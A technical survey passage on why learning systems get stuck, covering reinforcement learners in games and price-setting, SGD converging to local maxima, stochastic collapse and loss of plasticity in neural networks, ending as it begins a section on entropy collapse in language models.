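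*Exploring Starts Are Not Enough* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026) introduces a problem with three situations arranged in a ring. In each, the learner can move on for a reward of 1 or stay for a reward of 0. Always moving is best and is worth about 5.3, after discounting and allowing for a 10% chance that the episode ends at each step. But from one set of starting estimates, 99.6% of runs converged to estimates of about 1.6 for both moving and staying in every situation. At that point the learner keeps switching between policies, most of which choose to stay in at least one situation.

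This happens because the estimate for "stay" changes in larger steps than the estimate for "move". The learner has updated "move" more often by this point, so its average rests on more data and each new result changes it less. If noise briefly makes "move" look better everywhere, the learner follows the best policy, under which moving is worth 5.3 and staying once before moving on is worth about 4.3. Both values are far above 1.6, so both estimates rise. But the estimate for "stay" rises in larger steps and overtakes "move" in some situation, so the learner leaves the best policy again.

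Oliviers and Vinnicombe's remedy is to divide the learning rate by the probability that the episode starts with that action, given the situation. If the learner starts with one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the first action's rate is multiplied by about 1.1 and the second's by 10, so both estimates move towards their targets at the same average speed. They proved that this method reaches the best policy with probability 1, provided that the rate before division shrinks suitably and that the probability of starting with any given situation and action never falls below some fixed minimum. A designer needs to know only how the system picks actions within a situation, which is far easier than tracking how often each situation occurs.

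The proof covers the version that updates only the starting pair. The more common version updates every pair that occurs in the episode, and for that version Oliviers and Vinnicombe needed a ring of thirteen situations. The averages there settle at a wrong point when there is no noise. The evidence for the noisy case comes from 40,000 simulated runs of a billion steps each. The share of runs that escaped fell from roughly 19% when each "stay" estimate began with a weight of 3,000 observations to about 0.01% when it began with a weight of 12,000. Oliviers and Vinnicombe continued a sample of the trapped runs to a trillion steps, and none escaped.

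Both examples choose the starts with a rule that depends on the learner's current estimates. Oliviers and Vinnicombe designed this rule to produce the failure, so the examples refute any general guarantee but do not show that the failure is common in practice.

The learning rates in these examples all shrink. Using a single fixed rate for every action would remove the imbalance caused by counting past data, but not the imbalance caused by trying some actions more often than others. Oliviers and Vinnicombe also simulated an older example by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, which has one situation and two actions. In it, 90% of the episodes start with the action that currently looks worse. From some starting estimates, the average updates lead to a tie between the two actions. With a small fixed rate, the estimates would follow the same average path and could stay near the tie for a very long time,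 although their noise would never die out.

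## Several learners together: games and pricing

A learner that shares its environment with other learners can get stuck in a state it would leave if it were alone, because the reward for each of its actions depends on what the others do. Two learners can reach a pair of actions, each of which makes the other worth repeating, so neither learner gets a result that would change its behaviour.

The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, yet both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect.

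Suppose a player repeats an action more often after a payoff above 2 and less often after a payoff below 2. If the other player tosses a coin every round and never learns, cooperation pays 3 or 0 and defection pays 4 or 1. Each action pays less than 2 half the time, so the player never settles on either. But if the other player learns by the same rule, neither will stop cooperating once both are certain to cooperate, because each then gets 3 in every round.

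### Two outcomes that absorb

The rule in this example is a version of the one in Bush and Mosteller's 1955 book. Izquierdo (2008), in *Advancing Learning and Evolutionary Game Theory with an Application to Social Dilemmas*, sets it out in two steps. The player first compares the payoff with a fixed aspiration A:

s = (payoff − A) / (largest possible distance between a payoff and A)

The probability p of the action just taken then changes as follows:

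p ← p + ηs(1 − p) if s is positive or zero,
p ← p + ηsp if s is negative.

With payoffs of 0 and 1 and an aspiration A of 0, this rule is linear reward-inaction. A higher aspiration adds punishment, because a payoff below A makes the learner less likely to repeat the action.

Let A = 0.5 and η = 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma above. The largest distance from the aspiration is 3.5, so a payoff of 1 gives s = 1/7. If c is a player's probability of cooperating, one round changes it like this:

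| The player | The other player | Payoff | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 1 − c falls to 9/14 of its value |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | c falls to 13/14 of its value |
| defects | cooperates | 4 | c falls to half its value |
| defects | defects | 1 | c falls to 13/14 of its value |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both absorbing, since both pay more than 0.5. Suppose that each player starts by defecting with probability 0.9. After t rounds of mutual defection, each cooperates with probability 0.1 × (13/14)^t, so the chance that neither ever cooperates is

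∏ₜ (1 − 0.1 × (13/14)^t)² = 0.81 × 0.82 × 0.83 × ··· ≈ 0.056, for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The product stays above zero because, as in the single-learner proof, the chances of an interruption have a finite sum, here 2.8.

That 6% greatly understates the risk of ending in mutual defection, because most interruptions don't lead the pair away from it. The table shows that when only one player cooperates, both become less likely to cooperate again. Only a round in which both cooperate can lead the pair away from defection. The chance of such a round starts at 0.01 and shrinks by at least 14% with each round that passes without one, so the chance that one ever happens is at most 0.01/(1 − (13/14)²), or about 7%. The pair therefore ends in permanent mutual defection at least 92% of the time.

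When each player instead started with a 0.9 probability of cooperating, about 70% of Izquierdo and colleagues' 10,000 simulated runs ended in mutual cooperation and 30% in mutual defection. The same kind of product gives a probability of about 56% that neither player ever defects.

The drift alone would never lead to cooperation. Averaged over the four outcomes, the first player's probability of cooperating changes per round by

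−(η/7) · c₁ · [2c₂(1 − c₁) + (1 − c₂)],

which is negative unless c₁ is zero or both players are already certain to cooperate. Izquierdo proves a general version for games with two players and two actions. An absorbing outcome is unstable under the drift if it is not a Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one player could gain by changing action alone. With a small η, the pair would follow the drift and most likely end in mutual defection. The runs that end in cooperation do so because η is large enough for a few good rounds to settle the matter. For a single learner, a smaller η made it more likely that the rule would settle on the better action, but here it makes the outcome that is better for both players less likely.

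The number of absorbing outcomes depends on the players' aspiration level. All four outcomes are absorbing if the level is below 0, because every payoff then satisfies the players. Two are absorbing if it is between 0 and 1, and only mutual cooperation is absorbing if it is between 1 and 3. None is absorbing if it is above 3, because no outcome then satisfies both players.

### The same pair on three time scales

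*Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games*, by Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues (2007), characterised this rule for every game with two players and two actions. It uses two terms from Macy and Flache. A self-reinforcing equilibrium is an absorbing state in which both players get more than they aspire to. A self-correcting equilibrium is a point with zero drift, where the drift nearby brings the players back after a small disturbance.

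With an aspiration of 2, the prisoner's dilemma has one self-reinforcing equilibrium, mutual cooperation, and one self-correcting equilibrium, in which each player cooperates with probability 1/(1 + √3), or about 0.37. Each player's average payoff in the self-correcting equilibrium is about 1.7, compared with 3 under mutual cooperation.

For a small η, the pair behaves differently on three time scales:

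- In the medium run, the pair follows the differential equation towards 0.37. At η = 1/16, this takes a few dozen rounds.
- In the long run, it fluctuates around 0.37.
- In what Binmore and Samuelson called the ultralong run, it leaves and settles on mutual cooperation.

Izquierdo and colleagues proved in 2007 that if each player's aspiration is above the payoff they can secure alone (here 1) and at least one self-reinforcing equilibrium exists, the players converge to such an equilibrium with probability 1. If none exists, the long-run distribution of their behaviour does not depend on where they started.

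How long the pair stays near 0.37 depends heavily on η. In 1,000 simulated runs with η = 0.5, nearly all the pairs were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. With η = 1/16, the pairs were still clustered around 0.37 after 2,097,152 rounds.

The players can leave the low-payoff state through a long run of rounds in which both happen to cooperate. At η = 0.5, each such round removes a quarter of the distance to certain cooperation, so seven in a row raise both players' probability of cooperating from 0.37 to above 0.9. The chance of seven in a row is about 1 in 320. At η = 1/16, each round removes only 3% of the distance, so the same increase takes 58 rounds in a row, which has a chance of about 2 in 10¹⁹. Leaving without an unbroken run would also take far more joint cooperation than the drift allows for. Over two million rounds, the smaller rate therefore keeps the players locked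 in at a low payoff, even though both rates lead to the same final state.

Izquierdo shows that if players from a finite group meet at random, with aspirations between 1 and 3, all of them end up cooperating with probability 1, but this takes even longer as the group gets larger.

Occasional mistakes remove the absorbing states. Izquierdo and colleagues also simulated players who occasionally take the action they did not choose. Engineers deliberately build such mistakes into perturbed learning automata. With an aspiration of 2 and η = 0.5, one mistaken defection lowers both players' probability of cooperating from nearly 1 to about 0.5, but they usually recover quickly. At η = 0.25, the probability stays near 0.37 for much longer before cooperation returns.

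With an aspiration of 0.5, mistakes push the pair towards mutual defection. One mistaken defection can lead the pair away from cooperation, but one mistaken cooperation only makes both players more likely to defect. The simulations suggest that as mistakes become rarer, the pair spends nearly all its time at mutual defection, even when it starts at 0.9 and would usually settle on cooperation without mistakes.

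### Locking in with full information

A learner that works alone often locks in because it stops seeing what the other action would earn. Two learners can lock each other in even if both see what the other action would have earned in every round. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues, 2018) studies such learners in the Hawk–Dove game, in which two players compete for a prize worth 1. Two Doves share the prize and get 0.5 each. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 1 and the Dove gets 0. Two Hawks fight and get −0.5 each.

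Each player adds up what each action would have earned so far, multiplies the totals by η, and turns them into probabilities by softmax. Under the differential equation, if both players start out equally likely to play Hawk, both move to even odds. This balance is unstable. If one player becomes slightly more likely to play Hawk, Dove becomes the better reply for the other, which in turn makes Hawk more rewarding for the first. One player ends up always playing Hawk and the other always playing Dove, with the roles decided by chance. The pair's combined average payoff rises from 0.5 to 1, but the Dove player's payoff falls from 0.25 to 0. That player would earn even less by switching to Hawk alone.

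To see how the time to this outcome depends on noise, Realpe-Gomez and colleagues let the players update only after every batch of N rounds, using the average result, so that larger batches meant less noise. At η = 0.01, the time until both players were within 0.00001 of a pure action grew only logarithmically with N. Near the balance point, the drift itself widens any difference between the players, by a factor of e^(ηt/4) over t updates, from a starting size of order 1/√N. The difference therefore takes about (2/η) log N updates, plus a constant, to become large. At η = 0.01, a batch ten times larger delays the outcome by only about 460 updates.

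Forgetting a fixed fraction of the old totals at each update helps, because the totals then cannot grow without limit and neither action's probability can tend to zero. At η = 0.1, forgetting more than 2.5% per update makes even odds a stable balance, and the players fluctuate around it. With less forgetting, they still take up opposite roles, but each keeps some chance of playing the other action.

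### Two million steps of cooperation

Learners can also appear to have settled on cooperation when they have not. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) simulates two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The learners had no memory of earlier rounds and chose actions by softmax over their estimates. The learning rate was 0.01 and the discount factor γ was 0.8. In one run, starting from cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the learners soon cooperated almost all the time and kept doing so for about two million steps. Then cooperation collapsed, and after another long quiet phase the learners began to oscillate and would continue to do so forever.

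The delay occurs because the learner updates its estimate for defection only when it defects, which it rarely does. Lasting mutual cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Defecting once and then returning to mutual cooperation is worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, so a learner with correct estimates would prefer to defect. But the estimate for defection starts near zero. If it is 12 points below the estimate for cooperation, the learner defects about once in 160,000 steps, and each defection moves the estimate only 1% of the way to 17. For one learner alone, these waits add up to more than a million steps.

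A frozen estimate of this kind also traps single learners, but here it sustains the other player's payoff as well. In one example with γ = 0.97, cooperation lasts longer than any feasible simulation, although according to the equations it is not a true resting point. Goll and colleagues therefore recommend checking all of a learner's estimates, since some may still be changing when its behaviour looks stable.

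The phases of temporary cooperation also depended on the starting values. They did not occur when both estimates started at 25, the value of getting the highest payoff forever. With estimates that high, both actions turn out worse than estimated at first, so the learner keeps trying each of them.

### Sellers that learn their prices

Pricing programs face a problem similar to the prisoner's dilemma. Two sellers earn more if both charge a high price, but each can gain by undercutting the other. Economists worry that learning programs could keep prices high without any agreement between the firms that use them.

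In an influential set of simulations from 2020, Calvano and colleagues let Q-learning sellers set prices repeatedly. Each seller based its choice on the previous period's prices, usually charging the price with the highest estimated value but sometimes trying another at random. Prices stayed well above the competitive level. According to Xu and Zhao (2024), in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, the sellers seemed to have learned to punish price cuts. Other researchers have found high prices in auctions, financial markets and storage, even among sellers that did not remember earlier prices.

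A small example shows how sellers without memory can get stuck. Suppose customers buy ten units per period from the cheaper of two sellers, or five from each if the prices are equal. The sellers have no costs and can charge any whole number from 1 to 6. If both charge 6, each earns 30. If one cut its price to 5, it would earn 50. But if it last charged 5 when its rival did, it may estimate that a price of 5 earns only 25. Without exploration, and with no weight on future rewards, both sellers then charge 6 forever, because the 30 each earns exactly matches its estimate for that price.

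*Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2021) proved that learners of this kind always end in such a state, never in a cycle, when they do not explore. Each player's estimate for its current action then equals the payoff it gets, and its estimate for the other action is lower. If the starting estimates lie within the range of possible payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma can end only in mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Xu and Zhao extended the result to a class of games that includes price competition and auctions, and found that without exploration any shared price can last for ever.

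These proofs assume that the same pair of actions always gives the same payoffs. If sales varied at random, a run of poor sales could eventually lead the sellers to abandon a high price, just as a single greedy learner can drop the worse headline after several readers in a row do not click.

Exploration can also dislodge them, but slowly. With η = 0.1, the seller in the example must try the price of 5 three times before its estimate for that price rises above 30. If it explores in 1% of periods and picks among the six prices at random, this takes about 1,800 periods. With η = 0.01, it needs 23 tries, which take nearly 14,000 periods. If exploration fades before then, the seller keeps the high price.

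### A learned strategy or unfinished learning

Economists disagree about why the prices stay high in the simulations. One explanation is that the sellers learn a strategy that makes undercutting unprofitable. The other is that they stop exploring before they discover that undercutting is profitable.

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) supports the first explanation with a proof. It shows that learners that remember the previous round and play against a copy of themselves can move from always defecting to a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. A player using this strategy repeats its action after a high payoff and changes it after a low one.

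This strategy punishes defection. With the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 again, suppose that one of two cooperating players defects, so it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In the next round the defector repeats its action and the other player changes, so both defect and get 1. Both then change, and cooperation returns. Compared with continued cooperation, the defector gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second. If γ is above 1/2, defecting therefore leaves it worse off, and a player that fully understood the game would have no reason to deviate.

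If the learner doesn't explore, the proof requires its starting estimates to be high enough. Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to learners that explore, and they saw the same behaviour in experiments with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network supplies the estimates. The proof is limited as a model of a market because it covers two actions rather than many prices, and because a learner playing against its own copy is always in step with its opponent, as two firms' separate programs would not be.

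Xu and Zhao argue for the second explanation. They proved that if sellers without memory keep exploring at a constant rate, the share of time they spend at the lowest price goes to 1 as this rate goes to zero. The proof rests on an asymmetry like the one for mistakes in the prisoner's dilemma. From any other resting state, a series of experiments by one seller at a time can lead down to the lowest price, but once both sellers charge it, a seller that raises its price alone earns nothing.

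They also simulated price competition. When exploration faded exponentially, prices stayed high for a wide range of learning rates if γ was high. Prices fell as γ fell, and were competitive at γ = 0. When exploration stayed at a small constant rate, prices over the last 10,000 periods were competitive if γ was below about 0.75.

According to Xu and Zhao, γ matters even to sellers that have no memory because it inflates their estimates. In the example above, suppose that γ = 0.9 and that early exploration has left a seller with a highest estimate of 200, for the price of 1. The seller charges 1, wins the whole market and earns 10. The update then moves the estimate towards 10 + 0.9 × 200 = 190, so it falls even though the seller could not have done better at that price. Further wins lower it until a higher price has a better estimate. Prices therefore repeatedly fall as the sellers undercut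 each other, then jump up again. Eventually both sellers may jump to the same high price by coincidence. The estimate for that price rises while the others stay unchanged, and if exploration has become rare by then, the sellers stay at that price.

The theorem shows that high prices do not require a learned strategy, since sellers without memory cannot punish anyone for an earlier price cut. It does not show that unfinished learning explains the results of Calvano and colleagues, whose sellers did have memory, so Xu and Zhao's general conclusion that failure to learn drives this kind of collusion goes further than their proof. The theorem also describes what happens as time grows without limit and exploration vanishes, so even sellers without memory could keep prices high for as long as anyone uses them.

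The outcome also depends on how learners explore. If they pick other actions uniformly at random, two simultaneous experiments are much rarer than one, which favours defection. Under softmax, the chance of an experiment depends on how bad the action looks. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a cooperating player may estimate defection up to 2 points lower, while two defecting players may each estimate cooperation up to 1 point lower. At low temperatures, where softmax rarely picks the action that looks worse, one defection across a gap of 2 is about as rare as two simultaneous cooperations across gaps of 1. Small differences in payoffs or in η can then change which outcome is favoured. The published version of Dolgopolov's paper gives an exact condition on the learning rate and the payoffs that determines whether the players end up cooperating or defecting as exploration goes to zero.

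How a regulator could respond depends on why prices are high. If the cause is unfinished learning, better information about untried prices should bring the high prices down. Xu and Zhao cite work by Asker and colleagues in which sellers updated their estimates for all prices in every period, including prices they had not charged, and the high prices disappeared.

Xu and Zhao also suggest a minimum price. With a floor of 3 in the example, a seller that wins the market at the lowest price earns 30, and the update moves its estimate of 200 up towards 210. Undercutting then continues down to the floor, which is above the competitive price of 1 but well below 6. Neither remedy would necessarily work on sellers that had learned to punish price cuts, because such sellers could already have accurate estimates of what undercutting earns and still earn more by avoiding it.

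## Neural network weights that stop responding to new data

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and sends the output to the next layer. Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD calculates the network's error, called the loss, on one example or a small batch and moves every weight in the direction that reduces it. The drift is the average gradient over all examples, and the noise comes from choosing examples at random.

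For some values of the weights, the gradient is zero on every example, so the updates have neither drift nor noise. The same is true of linear reward-inaction when the software shows only one headline. SGD with a fixed learning rate can converge to such a point even if the average update at nearby weights leads away from it.

### A weight that shrinks while its average grows

Suppose a model has a single weight w, and each example multiplies w by either 1 − 0.9η or 1 + 0.95η with equal probability. The average factor is 1 + 0.025η, so the average update moves w away from zero at every learning rate η. The average loss is −0.0125w², which is highest at w = 0.

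With η = 0.1, the two factors are 0.91 and 1.095. Over a long run, each occurs about half the time, and applying each once multiplies w by 0.91 × 1.095, or about 0.996. A weight that starts at 1 therefore typically falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ after 10,000 steps. But the average over many runs rises to about 7 × 10¹⁰, because a few runs end with weights large enough to dominate it. Fewer than 3% of runs end above their starting value.

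In general, the product of the two factors is

(1 − 0.9η)(1 + 0.95η) = 1 + 0.05η − 0.855η².

This is below 1 when η exceeds 0.05/0.855, or about 0.058. The push away from zero is proportional to η and the effect of the noise to η², so the noise wins at higher rates. (Above about 1.56, the steps overshoot zero by so much that w grows in size again.)

A learning rate below 0.058 prevents weights from getting permanently stuck at zero, but they can still be slow to move away from it. The typical weight grows fastest at η ≈ 0.029, and even then it takes about 6,300 steps to grow tenfold.

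### Convergence to local maxima

Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, proved a general version. Let each step multiply w by 1 − ηh, where h varies randomly from example to example. If

E log|1 − ηh| < 0,

the probability that w is further from zero than any given distance tends to zero. Taking logarithms turns the product of the factors into a sum, and the central limit theorem then shows that the sum almost always ends up far below zero.

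Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that w converges to zero only under this condition. To a good approximation for small η, the condition is

η > −2E[h] / E[h²],

which again gives 0.058 for the weight above. The top of the fraction measures how strongly the average gradient leads away from zero, and the bottom measures the noise. They also showed why an analysis based on averages misses the problem: from almost any starting point, the average distance from such a point does not tend to zero, even when nearly every run converges to it. Earlier proofs that SGD escapes from such points, like Pemantle's theorem, rely on noise at the point itself.

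The 2021 paper gives an example where the loss has two minima, one on each side of the maximum. At a learning rate of η = 0.8, no run settled at either minimum, although many started close to one. The paper also proves that for some losses, escaping a maximum can take arbitrarily long, even with the best learning rate up to 1.

The same thing happened in a tiny neural network with one hidden unit and two weights, w₁ and w₂. The input is always 1, and the network outputs w₂w₁². The correct output is −1 or 2 with equal chance, so the best output is 0.5, with an average squared error of 2.25. At a learning rate of η = 0.001, all the runs reached this minimum. At η = 0.1, all 1,000 runs converged to w₁ = w₂ = 0, where the network outputs 0 and the error is 2.5. The gradient there is zero for both correct outputs, so SGD cannot leave. Above about η = 0.108, the weights grew without limit, and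 runs just below that rate showed almost no sign of this.

Ziyin and colleagues built these examples as worst cases and describe them as toy problems far from practice. They left open whether large networks converge to local maxima. Trained networks often end at points where the loss still curves downwards in some directions, but SGD could also have been slowly escaping those points when training stopped.

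### Stochastic collapse

Large networks contain many states that SGD cannot leave, and these involve single units or pairs of units rather than the whole network. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, described two types:

- **Vanished units.** If all the weights into and out of a unit are zero, then with most common unit functions no example can change any of them.
- **Identical units.** If two units in the same layer have the same weights, every example gives both the same gradient. They stay identical, and the network in effect has one unit fewer.

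A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs that could merge in this way.

Gradient noise can draw a network towards these states. In one dimension, Chen and colleagues found that SGD, approximated in continuous time, is attracted to such a state at zero if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0.

L″ is the curvature of the average loss and is negative at a maximum. D measures the noise, which is proportional to η divided by the batch size. For the single weight above, the condition is again η > 0.058. With more dimensions, the proof gives only a sufficient condition.

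They then trained two standard image-recognition networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and found large groups of units with nearly identical weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent units. The effect of batch size was less regular, although the theory might suggest that smaller batches would act like higher rates. They counted units as identical even when their weights differed by about a tenth of their size, so the results show that the networks came close to states they could not leave, but don't prove that they were permanently stuck.

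The collapse did not harm these networks either. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained networks at a rate of 0.1 and then cut it to 0.01 at different times. Although training loss and test accuracy had stopped improving after 10,000 steps, the networks that stayed at the higher rate for longer had fewer independent units and were more accurate after the cut. In a simplified linear model, they showed that collapse stops a network from learning weak patterns, which are mostly noise. Having fewer units can therefore help while the data stay the same, but the network may need the lost units if the data change.

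Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, connect collapse to this later difficulty. They proved that units with identical outputs keep producing identical outputs under both SGD and Adam, a popular optimizer that scales each weight's steps by its recent gradients. This holds even if the units' individual weights differ, as long as certain sums of weights match. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) also reports that Adam-type methods converge to such states.

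To test the theorem, Joudaki and colleagues made a larger network by copying the units of a trained one. Under plain SGD, the copies stayed the same and the larger network learned no better than the original. In simple layered networks, a single step with added noise 1% as large as the gradient was enough to start separating the copies. Vision transformers, a more complex type of image network, moved only slightly from the copied state after a small disturbance.

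The theorem also covers frozen units. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which passes on positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. If a unit's sum is negative for every example, its output and gradient are both zero, and its incoming weights stop changing. The unit may become active again if the data or the outputs of earlier layers change.

### Slower learning on new tasks

A network with frozen or duplicate units can still learn with its remaining units. Researchers call the decline in its ability to learn new tasks "loss of plasticity". A network that has lost plasticity still responds to new data, but it needs more data to reach a given accuracy, or ends with lower accuracy than a fresh network would. At η = 0.1, by contrast, the tiny network above is stuck at a wrong answer and would output 0 however long its training continued. Loss of plasticity also differs from forgetting,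 in which the network loses what it learned earlier, and from a loss of variety in its outputs.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known, although psychologists had reported it around 2000. The researchers turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long sequence of tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart from 1,200 images, seeing each image 250 times. All the tasks were about equally hard, so falling accuracy meant the network was becoming worse at learning. It classified up to 88% of test images correctly in early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did either only slightly better than a linear model or worse, at every learning rate tested.

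In a second test, the network had to learn 100 classes of image, adding five at a time. For the first 40 classes it did better than a network retrained from scratch at each stage, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than the retrained network's. The learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.0008 during each stage and then started again at 0.1, so a network can lose plasticity even when the rate is not fixed.

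Their experiment with a simulated ant-like robot comes closer to lock-in. The robot learned to walk using PPO, a policy gradient method. With the floor's friction held constant, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every attempt, and it did not recover in the rest of the 50-million-step experiment, though it might have done so in a longer one. Dohare and colleagues attribute this to both forgetting and loss of plasticity, meaning that the robot lost a good way of walking and then could not relearn it.

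### Language models

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge looked for the same decline in eight language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the parameters that encode the vocabulary. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (word fragments) per language, and repeated the cycle with fresh text. The learning rate was constant after a short warm-up at the start of each language. At the end of each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese and measured how fast its error fell.

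At first, earlier training helped most of the models learn Vietnamese. Eventually, further training made every model slower to learn it. The effect was small, and it began later in larger models. For a model with P parameters, the researchers estimated that it begins after about

1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.827

languages, counting repeats. A model ten times larger thus lasts only about 6.7 times as long. By extrapolation, the decline would begin after 1.8 trillion tokens in a model with a billion parameters and after about 9 trillion in one with seven billion. These figures go well beyond the sizes tested. They are, however, consistent with an earlier study by Springer and colleagues, which found that some billion-parameter models became harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion tokens.

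The three smallest models that the researchers also trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages came to learn more slowly too. Networks can therefore lose plasticity without a change of task, though a change may worsen the loss. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, blended each task into the next on four benchmarks and found that networks kept their plasticity much longer than with sudden changes. They argue that a small change moves the best nearby solution only slightly, so the network can follow it, whereas a large change can leave the network near a poor solution to the new task. Gradual change seems to reduce the problem but not remove it, since networks still lost plasticity in one of Dohare and colleagues' tests, in which the input changed one bit at a time.

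### No single cause

Researchers first suspected that networks stop responding to new data because some of their units become inactive. When Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a sequence of handwriting tasks at a learning rate of 0.01, up to 25% of the units were permanently inactive after 800 tasks. With Adam, the share rose to about 60%, and the loss of plasticity was much more severe.

The language models fit this explanation less well. In the model with 53 million parameters, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But in the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity of the three that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues examined in detail, the share of such units did not grow after the fifth cycle. Weight size was not consistently related to the loss of plasticity either. The researchers had also reset the optimizer before training on each language,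 so misleading averages of old gradients cannot be the main cause.

Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt (2025), in *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability*, tested six proposed warning signs, including weight size, gradient size and the curvature of the loss. For each sign, they found a pair of networks in which it was misleading. For example, two networks' weights grew by similar amounts, but only one stopped learning.

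### When a fixed rate does not stay fixed

A fixed η can have a smaller and smaller effect as training goes on. Many modern networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. Multiplying all the weights before such a layer by the same positive number then leaves the network's output unchanged, so what matters is the size of each step relative to the weights. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, call this the effective learning rate. If ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights, it equals

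η/‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent, and η/‖θ‖ for Adam.

If the weights triple in size while η stays fixed, the effective learning rate falls to one ninth of its original value under plain gradient descent, or one third under Adam.

The weights of such a network tend to grow because rescaling them does not change the loss. The gradient g is then at right angles to the weights, and by Pythagoras' theorem each plain gradient step makes them longer:

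‖θ − ηg‖² = ‖θ‖² + η²‖g‖².

*SingularClip* (2026) lists the resulting fall in the effective learning rate as one of three main mechanisms of plasticity loss, alongside inactive units and out-of-date optimizer statistics. The effective rate may therefore shrink even when a designer fixes η to keep a system adaptable.

Lyle and colleagues counteract this by scaling the weights back to their original size and raising the rate again from time to time. They tested the method on a network that was learning modular addition. The network had memorized its training examples within about a thousand steps but answered new ones badly. Raising the effective rate at any point in training could make it learn the general rule. The method also helped image classifiers whose dataset grew over time, and reinforcement learners. The increase has to be temporary because the network needs small steps to make fine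 adjustments.

This work concerns a different form of plasticity loss from that in Dohare and colleagues' experiments. Some networks can no longer fit new training data well. Others fit the new data but do badly on examples they have not seen, because features learned from early data interfere. It is unclear whether the two problems have the same cause.

The effective rate can also become too high. Baveja and colleagues trained a small network with Adam on 40 tasks in which it had to memorize random labels, with a penalty on large weights. Its effective step size rose from task to task until noise dominated the updates, and accuracy fell to the level of guessing. When they adjusted each layer's rate to stay below a limit calculated from the gradient noise and how erratically the curvature of the loss varied, the same network kept improving. Networks differ in whether they need a higher or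 lower learning rate to start learning again, so a designer has to measure which problem is present.

### Repairing or preventing inactive units

Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which replaces a few little-used units during training. It rates each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent examples. It gives the lowest-rated units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement does not immediately change the network's output. It does not replace a new unit for a set number of updates, because the unit's initial rating of zero would otherwise cause it to be replaced next. In the 100-class test, the method replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates.

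This removed the loss of plasticity in that test, and the network kept learning across 5,000 of the two-class tasks. On the last of these, it reached its best accuracy after 10 passes through the data, while a completely reset network needed about 125. Penalizing large weights alone also worked well on the two-class tasks. For the walking robot, a penalty strong enough to prevent the collapse also kept the robot from finding better ways to walk. A weaker penalty combined with unit replacement did better.

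In *Load Balancing Neurons*, Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) measured how often each ReLU unit is active and reported that replacing units can create a new problem. A unit that is never active contributes nothing, while one that is always active only passes on a weighted sum, which a linear model could also do. On the two-class tasks, a replacement method called ReDO largely eliminated inactive units but left many others active almost all the time. On the 100-class test, it did worse than no repair.

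Robine and colleagues instead adjust each unit's threshold during training so that the unit is active for a moderate share of the examples. This keeps units useful without erasing what they have learned. The method matched or exceeded the replacement methods on both image tests and improved a reinforcement learner on Atari games. On the two-class tasks, a standard combination of normalization and a penalty on large weights also kept units in a healthy range. Normalization alone eventually made matters worse in Dohare and colleagues' handwriting tasks, so its effect seems to depend on what it is combined with.

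Replacement can still help after plasticity has declined. Joudaki and colleagues trained a network with plain SGD on 2.5 million examples of a changing problem, and its error rose. They then switched to continual backpropagation for another 2.5 million, and the error fell again. They do not know whether a network rescued this way can find solutions as good as those of one trained from scratch.

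## Language models that stop exploring during reinforcement learning

A language model can stop improving because its answers have become too similar, even if every unit in its network still works. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model itself produces, so an answer it never gives cannot earn a reward. Researchers call it entropy collapse when a model's outputs become less varied while its reward could still rise.

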